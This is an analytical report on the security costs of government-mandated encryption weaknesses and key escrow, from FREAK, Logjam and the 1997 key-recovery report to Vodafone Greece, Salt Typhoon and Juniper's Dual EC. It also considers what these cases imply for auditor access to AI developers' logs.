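Researchers could measure the harm from the short keys only fifteen years later. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called TLS, whose early versions included export-grade modes to satisfy the 1990s rules. Those modes used keys of at most 512 bits to set up a connection. Such keys have to be much longer than the 40-bit or 56-bit keys that scramble the data, because an attacker can break them by factoring, which is far quicker than trying every value. *Cryptography and Liberty* (Akdeniz, Clarke and colleagues, 1997) noted that RSA Laboratories already thought a large company could possibly break a 512-bit key in a reasonable time.

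In 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *A Messy State of the Union*, tested popular open-source TLS programs by sending them messages in the wrong order or leaving messages out. A correct program should break off the connection. Many carried on, and one of the resulting attacks became known as FREAK. It worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a server for an ordinary, strong connection.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to one for export-grade encryption.
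3. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit RSA key, signed with its real key.
4. The browser should reject this key, which it never asked for, but a faulty one accepts it.
5. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit key, recovers the secret that protects the connection and can read or alter everything on it.

Factoring the key took about 12 hours in 2015, too slow to attack a single connection. But many servers used the same temporary key until someone restarted them, so an attacker who factored it once could exploit it for weeks. In March 2015, 37 percent of the servers that browsers trusted still offered export-grade RSA. The NSA's website was among the vulnerable sites.

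A few months later, Adrian, Halderman and colleagues described a second attack, called Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another method for two computers to agree on a secret over an open line. Both computers use a large prime number that need not be secret. FREAK required a faulty browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, so even a browser that followed the protocol correctly could end up using a 512-bit prime.

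Most of the work in breaking such a connection depends only on the prime. The researchers spent a week on calculations for one common 512-bit prime, after which they could break any connection using it in about a minute. Breaking a thousand connections would therefore have taken about 11 minutes each, including the initial week. Among the million most visited sites, 8.4 percent of those using TLS were vulnerable, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers shared a single prime. One week of computing was enough to attack about 7 percent of the TLS sites.

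These figures show the share of servers open to attack, not how many people lost anything. An attacker also needed a position on the network between the user and the site. Adrian and colleagues also estimated that a government could break the 1024-bit primes then in common use, which would expose many more connections. No export rule had required those primes, so that larger risk should not be attributed to the 1990s policy.

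### Why the weak modes lasted

The January 2000 rule let companies ship stronger encryption but did not require anyone to remove the old, weak kind. Server operators had a reason to keep it, since customers with old browsers might otherwise be unable to connect. Keeping it also seemed harmless, because a browser and a server were supposed to choose the strongest mode they shared, so a modern browser should never have ended up with the weak one. Many operators probably never made a decision and just ran their software's default settings.

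After researchers publicised FREAK, the share of trusted servers offering export-grade RSA fell from 37 percent to 6.5 percent within the year. Operators would be unlikely to have disabled it so quickly if many customers had still depended on it. The weak modes were therefore probably of little use to anyone except a possible attacker for most of the fifteen years.

FREAK and Logjam worked because the government had limited export-grade encryption to short, 512-bit keys. No escrow agent held copies of those keys. A product with key recovery could have used longer ones. The attacks are therefore strong evidence of the harm done by weakening everyone's protection, but they can't be used to estimate how often escrow agents lose keys. For AI, they are relevant to a rule that would make developers weaken their security for every user, and much less relevant to one that would give an auditor a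 key to well-protected logs.

Experience with the export rules suggests that a feature built to satisfy a government can remain in use long after the government stops asking for it. The same could have happened with key recovery. When Adam Back published the NSA's key in 2002, two years after the rules changed, he wondered how many people were still unknowingly using export versions of Lotus Notes.

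## The cryptographers' 1997 report on the risks of key recovery

In late January 1997, a month after the Commerce Department published its offer to exporters, a group of cryptographers met at Sun Microsystems in California to discuss what key recovery would involve if governments got the system they wanted. Eleven people signed the resulting report, including Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper; Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA; and Whitfield Diffie, who with Martin Hellman had invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets without first sharing a key.

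Abelson and colleagues issued the report on May 27, 1997, and added a preface answering critics to the second edition in June 1998. They took the government's requirements as given and asked what any system would need in order to meet them, without assessing any particular product or how much key recovery would help the police. They found that any such system needs a long-lived secret that someone has to guard and a route, outside the user's control, to the readable text.

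### Three requirements

In the 1998 preface, Abelson and colleagues trace most of the danger to three things that governments wanted and ordinary customers did not.

Investigators wanted access without the user's knowledge. A company recovering one of its own keys has no reason to hide this from the employee, and open records help expose fraud and mistakes. Covert recovery removes that check, because the people with the strongest motive to notice misuse never learn that someone used their key.

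Governments also wanted key recovery in all encryption, whether or not it helped the person encrypting. Live telephone calls were among the things officials most wanted to cover, but callers hardly ever need key recovery. If the key to a call is lost or damaged, the two telephones can detect the problem at once and set up a new key.

Finally, governments wanted the decrypted text quickly and at any hour. US rules allowed two hours, and a British proposal of March 1997 allowed one. A bank might sensibly keep its spare keys in a safe deposit box, but then it could not meet a two-hour deadline in the middle of the night. Key holders would instead need a network connection to the police, and the cryptographers thought a network linking so many police forces and key holders would be extraordinarily difficult to secure.

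Their central claim is that these requirements create the risk however the system is built, whether one agency or many companies hold the keys, whether the agents hold whole keys or split ones, and whether they release keys or only decrypted text.

Taken literally, that claim goes too far, and the report partly corrects it. Near the end, it lists the scope of an agent's own key, meaning how much a thief could open with it, as one of the most important factors in a system's cost and security. If an agent has one key for all its customers, that key is a "global, single point of failure". An agent with a separate key for each customer avoids this, but has to create, deliver and protect many more keys. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that no design meeting all three requirements can remove the risk, though the design greatly affects how large it is.

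### The list of costs

Without key recovery, designers can usually build a system in which only the user's own key can unlock the text. Key recovery adds another way to read the text, and its use is hidden. It also gives insiders new power. A recovery agent's employee might sell keys or give in to blackmail, and a national police agency might use its access to help its own country's companies.

Thieves could also attack the agent that held all the keys instead of attacking thousands of users one at a time. Every encrypted message or file would have to carry a note of where investigators could obtain its key, and thieves could use the same note to find the agent.

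Losing forward secrecy also costs money. Telephones that destroy the key at the end of a call have to protect it for only a few minutes, but with key recovery, someone has to pay to protect that key, or the means to rebuild it, for years.

A less obvious danger is that thieves could use the recovery system itself to get keys. A recovery agent has to be sure that a request really comes from the police, and identity papers are easy to forge. Electronic signatures are better, but a thief who stole one officer's signing key could sign convincing requests for many other people's keys. Signing keys don't need backup copies, because an owner who loses one can get another. But in the 1990s people often used the same key for signing and encryption, so it would have been hard to keep signing keys out of the recovery system.

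Abelson and colleagues then tried to show how large a worldwide system might be by 2000:

- thousands of encryption products, up from more than 800 in the late 1990s
- thousands of recovery agents around the world
- over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone, and more abroad
- an estimated 100 million internet users, most of them likely to encrypt regularly
- tens of millions of public and private key pairs, or more
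- hundreds of billions of session keys

For each request, an agent would have two hours to identify the officer, check the court order and its dates, confirm whose data it covered, recover the key, put it in the right format, send it securely and keep a record. The agent might not have time to investigate anything that looked odd.

These figures describe the size of the task, not the risk. The number of session keys is the least informative. *The Risks of Key Recovery* acknowledges that an agent holding one key for each user or device never has to handle session keys individually. The number of police agencies matters more, because at any of the 17,000 a thief could steal a login or a dishonest officer could file a false request.

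The cryptographers also thought that any recovery system would probably contain some undiscovered weakness that let strangers read data, because researchers had found flaws in most of the designs proposed so far, including Clipper. Clipper is weaker evidence than it sounds, since its flaws threatened the government's access and not, as the National Academies noted in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), the privacy of users' calls. Those flaws show that even the NSA makes mistakes in this kind of design, but it is an inference that such mistakes would expose users' conversations.

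The remaining costs are financial. Agents would need secure equipment and trusted staff around the clock, and everyone who used encryption would share the expense, including people whose data no investigator would ever want. Software companies would have to build recovery into their products, and they might respond to the delay by leaving encryption out or doing it badly. Governments would have to test products and audit agents. Users would have to choose an agent and keep track of it for years, because it could still decrypt their old files after it went bankrupt or a competitor bought it.

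Abelson and colleagues wrote that the total cost could reach many billions of dollars, but did not show how they arrived at that figure. They also wrote that nobody had yet described a workable economic model for key recovery. Their report is therefore a poor guide to the size of the cost, though it is a good guide to who would pay it.

### Businesses that keep their own keys

The cryptographers had little objection to a business keeping spare keys to its own stored files. Usually only a few people need to recover any particular key, and they often work in the same place and know one another. The report compares the process to replacing a lost office key. A supervisor who receives a strange request by telephone can check who is calling by asking about something they both remember, but a key-recovery agent dealing with thousands of police forces can't.

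A business can also decide when to destroy its spare keys and can keep them offline. Many businesses don't need key recovery, because they keep an unencrypted backup on tape in a locked room.

By 2018 ordinary computers had something similar. According to the National Academies, the BitLocker feature in Microsoft Windows escrows the key to an encrypted disk by default, though the user can ask for the copy to be deleted, and Apple offers a comparable option on the Mac. Customers benefit from the arrangement and can refuse it, so these products are decent evidence that people will accept escrow on those terms. But their wide use is only weak evidence that the keys are safe, so it does little to counter the 1997 argument.

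### Four questions for later cases

The three requirements and the concession about businesses can be turned into a test for other kinds of access, with four questions: whether the access happens without the user's knowledge, whether it covers everyone, whether the holder must deliver quickly at any hour, and whether an outsider holds the means of access. The answers differ among the arrangements of the 1990s.

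| Arrangement | Covert? | Universal? | Fast? | Held by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Yes | No, though officials wanted wide use | Yes, with a two-hour target | Yes, two federal bodies |
| Recovery agents under the 1996 export rule | Yes | No, only products exported on those terms | Yes, within two hours | Usually, though an independent unit inside a company could qualify |
| Lotus Notes, International Edition | Yes | All users of that edition | Less so, since each document needed a 40-bit search | Yes, the NSA |
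| A company's spare keys to its own files | No | No | Rarely | No |

If all four answers are yes, the 1997 objections apply in full. For each no, the holder can use a safeguard. If access is not secret, the user can object to it. If access is not urgent, the holder can keep the key offline and check each request carefully. If access is limited to a few systems, a failure harms fewer people.

The test also covers cases where no one holds a decryption key. In 2015, the cryptographers argued that their analysis applied equally to a company that gave the police direct access to readable data, because a thief could use the same route. Most AI developers hold readable data, so the analysis would apply to them if they gave the police such access.

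### The chance of a breach and the size of the loss

A simple calculation shows how much the number of key holders affects the risk of a breach. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often escrow agents lose keys. Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year, and breaches are independent.

If an organisation with a full copy of a key has a 1 percent chance each year of losing it to a thief, its chance of losing it within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. If five organisations each hold a full copy, as could happen if five governments each insisted on one, a thief needs to succeed against only one of them, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent.

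Suppose three agents each hold one part of the key and any two parts can rebuild it. A thief has to breach at least two agents. The chance of that in a given year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the risk with a single holder.

But the police need a channel for sending requests to the agents and collecting the parts. Someone who takes over that shared channel can request every part without breaking into any agent. If the channel has a 0.5 percent chance of a breach each year, the total yearly risk becomes 1 − (0.9997 × 0.995), or about 0.53 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the channel, so requiring a third part or adding more agents would hardly reduce it.

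Splitting the key is still worthwhile in this example. A single holder would also need a request channel, which would raise its yearly risk to about 1.5 percent, and splitting the key removes roughly two-thirds of that risk.

The calculation also assumes that the agents replace the parts every year. If the parts never change, a thief can steal one this year and another eight years later. The chance of losing two of the three over a decade, ignoring the channel, is then about 2.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

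These figures cover the chance of a breach but not how much a thief gets from one. Imagine an agent that holds the keys of a million people and has a 1 percent chance of a breach each year. It loses an average of 10,000 keys a year, but it loses none in most years and a million in a year with a breach. A thousand agents with a thousand customers each, and the same chance of a breach, also lose an average of 10,000 keys a year. They will almost certainly suffer several breaches every year, but each breach exposes at most a thousand people.

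Real holders would not all have the same 1 percent risk. A store of a million keys attracts more capable thieves, while small agents have less money to spend on security. Five full copies are worse than either arrangement because they add places to attack without reducing what a thief gets from each one.

### Replies from supporters of key recovery

Abelson and colleagues wrote that, by June 1998, nobody had published a substantive answer to their technical concerns. They did describe some objections, but in their own summary, which may not represent the critics fairly.

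Supporters of escrow had long argued for splitting keys to avoid a single point of compromise. The cryptographers agreed that splitting reduces the danger, but said that cutting a key in two at least doubles the agents' costs, since each part is usually as large as the whole key and needs the same protection. Someone also has to bring the parts together quickly, and both the system that does this and the rebuilt key become new targets. The worked example suggests that they were right about the new targets, but also that splitting a key can be well worth the extra cost.

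Some critics accused the cryptographers of assuming one huge central system. The cryptographers replied that they had also considered decentralised systems, and that the risks came mainly from what governments wanted the systems to do.

Companies in the Key Recovery Alliance were already developing products, as other critics pointed out, but many of these were for narrow uses, where a buyer could weigh the added risk against the benefit. The cryptographers also noted that a prototype can show that authorized people are able to recover a key, but that it is much harder to show that nobody else can, a difference that applies well beyond encryption. The export rules concentrated on authorized recovery.

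The last objection was that the benefits of key recovery outweighed its drawbacks. Abelson and colleagues said that this was for policymakers and the market to judge, and that supporters of key recovery had to make the case. That is a fair limit for a technical report, but it leaves open whether governments should have required key recovery, because a reader could accept all the drawbacks listed and still think that catching more criminals justified them.

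### "Keys Under Doormats"

The argument returned in 2014, when FBI director James Comey warned that encryption was shutting out investigators who had court orders. In January 2015, British prime minister David Cameron said that the state, with a warrant, should be able to read any form of communication. All eleven people who wrote the 1997 report then joined four new colleagues to write *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). *Keys Under Doormats* called what the two governments wanted "exceptional access" and concluded that it would do even more damage than key recovery would have done in the 1990s.

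One reason was that companies were rapidly adopting forward secrecy, which deletes encryption keys after use, and exceptional access would reverse this. For the police to be able to read messages up to a year old, someone would have to keep the keys to everyone's messages for a year, and anyone who stole those keys could read the messages too.

Another change was the spread of authenticated encryption, which uses one temporary key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An outsider with a copy of that key can read the message and also forge a new one that seems to come from the sender. Going back to separate keys would double the computing work and give programmers more chances to make mistakes.

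The number of people involved had also grown, and hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to add access features and test them. Testing would be harder because investigators would generally use those features in secret. Even in public designs, mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Cryptographers published the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to identify each other, in 1978, and nobody found a security flaw in it until 1995.

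"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) suggested that the greatest obstacle might be deciding which governments would have access. If people in China use a messaging program written in Britain, it is unclear whether the developer should have to give the Chinese police access. A single escrow agent for messages between the United States and China would have to satisfy both governments. The 1997 report had mentioned international abuse, but the problem was much more pressing by 2015 because small companies could reach users all over the world.

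"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) still accepted that key recovery works tolerably well inside companies. If a fraud investigator wants to open a London trader's laptop, the police can serve a decryption notice on the head of the bank, which holds the key. This approach fails outside a well-regulated industry in one country. The suspect may use software without escrow, or the organization that holds the key may be abroad or on the other side of a lawsuit.

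The cryptographers overstated one of their arguments, that the demand for rapid access would make it impractical to keep keys offline or to split them among several holders. Speed does make offline storage very difficult, but it does not rule out splitting. Clipper's planners had intended to send both halves of a key over a network within two hours. The need for speed forces the holders to rely on that network, which then becomes the weak point, as in the worked example.

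*Keys Under Doormats* also gives reason to be wary of forecasts by supporters of government access. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly predicted that within three years investigators would be able to understand no more than 40 percent of what they wiretapped, and perhaps none of it. The paper is less cautious about its authors' own record, stating that their 1997 findings helped persuade policymakers to drop key recovery. The Royal Holloway study of why the policy ended gives more of the credit to industry.

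### The 2018 framework

The National Academies then formed a committee of people with different views, including cryptographers, a former research director of the NSA and executives from Microsoft and Intel. The committee took no position on whether governments should require access. It wrote eight questions to ask about any proposal: how well it would work; what it would do to security, to privacy and civil liberties, and to trade and innovation; what it would cost and who would pay; whether it fitted existing law; how it would affect other countries and be affected by them; and whether anyone could oversee it properly.

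The committee accepted that exceptional access always weakens security somewhat and that its absence always hampers investigations somewhat, but it could not measure either effect. The FBI could count the phones it had failed to unlock, but the count did not show how many cases had collapsed as a result. Experts have no reliable way to measure how secure a computer system is, so they cannot measure how much less secure an access feature makes it. The committee noted that an unlikely failure could still affect every user of a system.

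The report's questions about security include whether anyone can tell that a thief has stolen the means of access, and whether the holder can cancel it. The four-part test leaves out both questions, though the answers affect the size of the loss. A thief gets much less if the holder notices the theft within a day and replaces the key than if nobody notices for a year. Clipper would have done badly here because its keys lasted for the life of the chip.

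### Proposals for secure access

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, made the most direct challenge to the 1997 report at a 2016 workshop. The National Academies' *Session 3. Security Risks of Architectures for Enabling Government Access to Plaintext* covers the workshop's technical debate. Lampson proposed using secret sharing to divide each escrowed key among several trusted agents. He granted that this would make systems less secure, but thought the added risk would be small compared with the security problems that computers already have.

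Lampson saw two main weaknesses. Every device would have to contain the agents' genuine public keys, not an attacker's substitutes, and users would have to trust the agents and their computers. He suggested building the system and offering $5 million to anyone who could break it.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats* but not the 1997 report, replied that enough trustworthy agents might be found, but that their computers would almost certainly share some software. A flaw in that software could expose all of them at once. In the worked example, such a flaw would have the same effect as a breach of the shared request channel.

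Blaze objected to how often the agents would have to act. He guessed that they might receive a request every hour, or even every 15 minutes. US courts reported 3,554 wiretaps in 2014, which is about one every two and a half hours, so his guess was high for wiretaps alone. But the 2018 committee thought that US police might ask for tens of thousands of phones to be unlocked each year, which is about the rate he guessed.

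Frequent use matters because the safest comparable systems are slow. Several people hold parts of the credentials behind the internet's directory of domain names, and they have to meet in person to use them. Meeting in person keeps the credentials off the network, but doing it every hour would be impractical.

Daniel Kahn Gillmor, another participant, added that the domain name system uses its keys for signing rather than decryption. A thief who steals a signing key has to send a forged signature to the victim, who may keep it and later discover the theft, while someone who steals a decryption key can read recorded messages for years without leaving a trace. Lampson's prize would not have solved this problem, since a foreign intelligence service would have had little reason to claim it.

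Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, made a different argument to the 2018 committee. Phone makers already guard a master key that they use to approve software updates, and a thief could do enormous harm with it. If customers trust a company to protect that key, Ozzie argued, they should be able to trust it with keys for unlocking phones.

Companies already protect their update keys, which is strong evidence that they can protect a valuable key. But the committee identified two differences between update keys and keys that unlock phones. Someone who steals an update key still has to write malicious software that works on the target, while someone who steals an unlocking key can use it at once on any phone they hold. Companies also use update keys rarely and let only a small group handle them. Handling thousands of police requests a year would probably require giving more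 staff access to unlocking keys, so more people could abuse them.

Other proposals reduce the danger by giving up some of what governments asked for in the 1990s. Lampson suggested keeping the escrowed key on the phone itself, locked with the agents' keys, so that a thief would need both the phone and the agents' cooperation. In one scheme the committee heard about, unlocking a phone would also freeze it and show the owner that someone had accessed it. Stefan Savage, of the University of California, San Diego, described a lock inside the phone that would open only after a delay, and only for someone who had the device.

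On the four questions, such access would be harder to hide and, in Savage's design, slower. That makes large-scale theft much harder, although Kevin Bankston warned at the 2016 workshop that some governments could seize phones in large numbers. The committee did not reach a verdict on any of the proposals presented to it, because none was detailed enough for a technical evaluation. Savage's lock might suit a phone in a police evidence room, but it could not provide a live wiretap, which must be secret and prompt.

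## Intruders in wiretap systems and stolen master keys

Clipper produced almost no evidence about theft, because so few people used it. Telephone wiretapping is a better source of evidence. A lawful intercept system is the equipment in a telephone network that carries out authorised wiretaps, and telephone companies in many countries have run such systems for decades. Ordinary calls pass through the company's exchange in readable form, so the system needs no decryption key for them, only a means of copying calls and a list of whose calls to copy. Judged by the four questions drawn from the 1997 report, such a system is covert, quick and able to reach every customer, but the telephone company usually runs it rather than an outside agent. Most AI developers resemble the telephone company, since they too hold readable data.

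### Vodafone Greece, 2004 to 2005

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, somebody installed hidden software on three exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network, and began tapping about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* (2007), using parliamentary testimony and technical documents. By then, nobody had found any recordings, and investigators did not know who was responsible.

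Ericsson, the Swedish company that made the exchanges, split wiretapping between two programs. One ran inside the exchange and copied a customer's calls to a second telephone line. The telephone company's staff entered each court order in the other, a management program. Each program kept a list of current wiretaps, so an auditor could compare the two lists. A tap in the exchange with no matching order was probably illegal.

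Early in 2003 Vodafone upgraded its exchanges to a version of Ericsson's software that included the copying program, but it had not bought the management program. The copying program was supposed to stay dormant. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords needed to activate it. The intruders activated it themselves. Vodafone had no management program in which their taps could leave a trace, and no list of lawful taps to compare with what its exchanges were doing.

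The eavesdroppers' software was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. It sent a copy of each tapped call to one of at least 14 mobile phones they had registered. It kept the list of targets in its own part of the exchange's memory, and it did not appear when technicians listed the programs running on the exchange.

The eavesdroppers exposed themselves by mistake when they updated their software on January 24, 2005. The update stopped some text messages from reaching their recipients. The exchange automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchange's routine copies of its memory and found the list of tapped numbers, then the eavesdroppers' software. They told Vodafone on March 4, almost seven months after the tapping began.

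Greek law was probably not the reason for the copying program. A Greek decree on procedures for lawful interception took effect only on March 10, 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered technicians to remove the intruders' software. According to BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair*, Ericsson had built its wiretapping functions to a European standard that the law required in many countries. Vodafone received part of that software without ordering it. The intruders then spied on the Greek government with a tool that existed, in effect, because other governments had required it.

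Without that tool, the eavesdroppers would have had to write their own program to copy calls. They might well have succeeded, since they had already altered 29 separate parts of the exchange's software undetected. But a larger program would have given them more chances to make the kind of mistake that exposed them. The intercept function made the operation easier and may have helped it last longer. Weak control over who could change the exchange's software did more harm, because it let the intruders in and would have let them do much else.

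The demand for wiretaps may also have contributed by giving telephone companies a reason not to encrypt calls from end to end. Vodafone encrypted calls between each phone and the nearest base station, but not inside its own network. Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that end-to-end encryption would have protected calls there, but would also have made lawful wiretaps very difficult.

### Salt Typhoon and the US intercept systems

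The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to design their networks to allow court-ordered surveillance, as Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* explains. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese state-backed hacking group, known in the security industry as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these networks.

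In a joint statement, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from multiple companies and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that investigators had demanded under court orders. The agencies did not disclose how many court orders this covered or whose they were.

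Only the last of these thefts clearly concerns lawful interception. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the hackers had breached several US companies' intercept systems. These systems hold the wiretap requests that police and the FBI submit. A foreign intelligence service may find the requests more useful than the calls themselves, because they could show which of its agents the FBI is watching, and so which to warn or withdraw.

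It is less clear whether the hackers used the intercept systems to listen to anybody. They targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign, and *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) connects this with the break-ins to telephone networks and their intercept systems. The joint statement lists the compromised communications and the copied court-order information separately and does not link either to particular equipment. Hackers deep inside a telephone network may be able to reach calls without using the intercept systems.

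A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) called the intercept systems just one of the campaign's several targets. Fortune (2024) reported that officials thought the hackers wanted wide access to Americans' information. Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, such as billing, so hackers could have stolen those records even if Congress had never passed the 1994 law.

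According to Defense-Aerospace, the hackers got in through old flaws in network equipment, including one in Cisco devices that dates from 2018, and with genuine passwords stolen in other break-ins, so they did not need the intercept systems to gain entry. They then moved to the systems that managed the network and, in several cases, to those used for surveillance.

T-Mobile's experience helps to separate the effect of the law from the effect of poor security. T-Mobile had the same legal duty to support wiretaps as its competitors, and the same hackers got into its network. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), its staff had spent months looking for suspicious activity. When they found a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, the head of security and three colleagues cut its cable. T-Mobile largely escaped a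 wider breach. The comparison is imperfect because the hackers may have tried harder elsewhere, but the 1994 law cannot explain why T-Mobile did better than competitors with the same duty.

The harm attributable to the law is therefore mostly the exposure of the surveillance list. Even that much is uncertain, because a telephone company that carries out court-ordered wiretaps has to keep some record of them whether or not a statute regulates its network design. A standing intercept system puts that record on a networked computer, next to the means of carrying out the order.

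### Counting the victims

The number of known victims has grown a great deal since 2024, though the published figures count different things. In April 2025 Nextgov/FCW reported that the hackers had entered at least nine US telecom companies and dozens more abroad. That August SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reported more than 200 targeted US companies. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reported that the FBI had told at least 600 organisations of the group's interest in their systems, though some of these organisations may have lost nothing.

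Investigators have also moved the start of the campaign back. The joint advisory that CISA (2025) and its foreign partners issued that month drew on investigations up to July 2025, and the text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre dates the activity to at least 2021. *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe* (Nusca, 2025) dates it to 2019. If either date is right, the hackers were inside some networks for years before anyone noticed.

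All these numbers are for the wider intrusion. Officials have given no comparable count of intercept systems, saying only "several", so it would be wrong to cite 200 companies or 80 countries as the scale of a wiretapping failure.

The same caution applies to a bipartisan House of Representatives investigation published in August 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States after the government moved against them. One of their networks appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Chen (2026), in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, reported that Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times rejected the findings. Data can cross a carrier's network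 without the carrier's help, so a route at best suggests that the carrier was involved. The finding also concerns ordinary network connections, not the intercept systems.

Washington has been slow to require better security. In June 2022, a study commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks, but the agency kept it from the public for four years. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who pressed for the study's release, as arguing that early publication would have given Congress time to impose mandatory standards and prevent the hacks. That is possible but hard to show. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not got in through SS7, an old signalling protocol among the weaknesses the study identified, although one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance.

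In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone companies, ruled that the 1994 law requiring these companies to let investigators wiretap also requires them to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of administration.

### The FBI's own records

A thief can learn who is under surveillance from the records of the agency that asked for the wiretap, as well as from the telephone company. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on an unclassified system that stores the results of pen registers and trap-and-trace orders. The results include the numbers a target calls and the numbers that call the target, but not what anyone says.

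The Justice Department told Congress about the breach, and people familiar with the notice told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed targets' phone numbers. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal details of people under investigation. The FBI said the intruder got in through a third party. Press reports have named China as a suspect, but Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the connection.

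This breach did not depend on any design requirement for telephone companies, because a company with perfect security would still have sent the data to the FBI, where it would have been just as exposed. Key-escrow proposals dealt mainly with the agent who held the key, and much less with what happened to the readable text once an investigator had it. A regulator that collects safety logs from several AI developers would have the same problem, and would be a more attractive target because one break-in could yield material from all of them.

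### Juniper's changed constant, 2008 to 2015

The Athens eavesdroppers used an access function as its makers had built it. At Juniper Networks, a Californian network equipment company, intruders took over a possible access path by changing one number.

Juniper's NetScreen devices encrypted the traffic that companies and government agencies sent over the internet between their own sites. Good encryption depends on random numbers, which a computer normally produces from a secret internal number that it keeps updating. Anyone who learns that number can predict the random numbers that follow and work out the encryption keys made from them. From October 2008, NetScreen's software used a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had designed and NIST had adopted as a standard.

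Dual EC relies on two fixed public values, P and Q. In a toy version that uses ordinary multiplication, suppose Q is 5, P is 15, and the generator's secret number is 7. The generator outputs 7 × 5, or 35, and then replaces the secret with 7 × 15, or 105. An eavesdropper who sees the 35 and knows that P is 3 times Q can multiply 35 by 3 to get the new secret, 105, and predict everything the generator does from then on.

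In the toy example, anybody can find the multiplier by dividing 15 by 5. The real P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to do the division. But someone who computed Q from P and a multiplier of their choice would know the multiplier. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later suggested that the NSA had designed the generator with this in mind.

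Matthew Green, a co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, was one of ten researchers who reverse-engineered Juniper's software. Their paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2018), compares the multiplier to an escrowed key, because whoever has it can read traffic that is secure against everybody else. Juniper used its own Q instead of the one in the NIST standard and has never explained how it generated that value, so nobody may ever have held the key to Juniper's original version.

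By September 2012 an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q. If anyone knew the multiplier for the old Q, it no longer worked, and the intruder presumably knew the multiplier for the new one. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code. The researchers confirmed that someone who chose Q could read the traffic. They bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections from recorded traffic alone.

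The 1990s debate was mostly about stolen keys. At Juniper, perfect protection for the original multiplier would not have stopped the intruder, who replaced the public value that corresponded to it. Butler Lampson's escrow proposal had a similar weakness, and an audit key for AI logs would have it too. If the logging software encrypts each record with a regulator's public key, an intruder who swaps in a different public key can read new records without stealing the regulator's private key, and the regulator may not find out until it tries to decrypt one.

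No test of the generator's output could have revealed the swap, because the output looked just as random with the new Q as with the old one. Juniper said in 2013 that a second generator scrambled Dual EC's output before use, which would have blocked the attack. But because of a programming error, the second generator never ran in the standard configuration, and an accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing the error.

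### Who wanted Dual EC at Juniper

No law required Juniper to use Dual EC. According to SecurityWeek, the company told Congress that it had added the generator at a customer's request, but did not name the customer. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) identified the customer as the US Department of Defense. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said that the Pentagon had made some future contracts conditional on Dual EC, though the same standard included three less controversial generators. The Pentagon declined to discuss the matter.

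Bloomberg also identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper had noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014 but thought they were unrelated attempts to steal trade secrets. If this account is right, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a feature that another government had insisted on.

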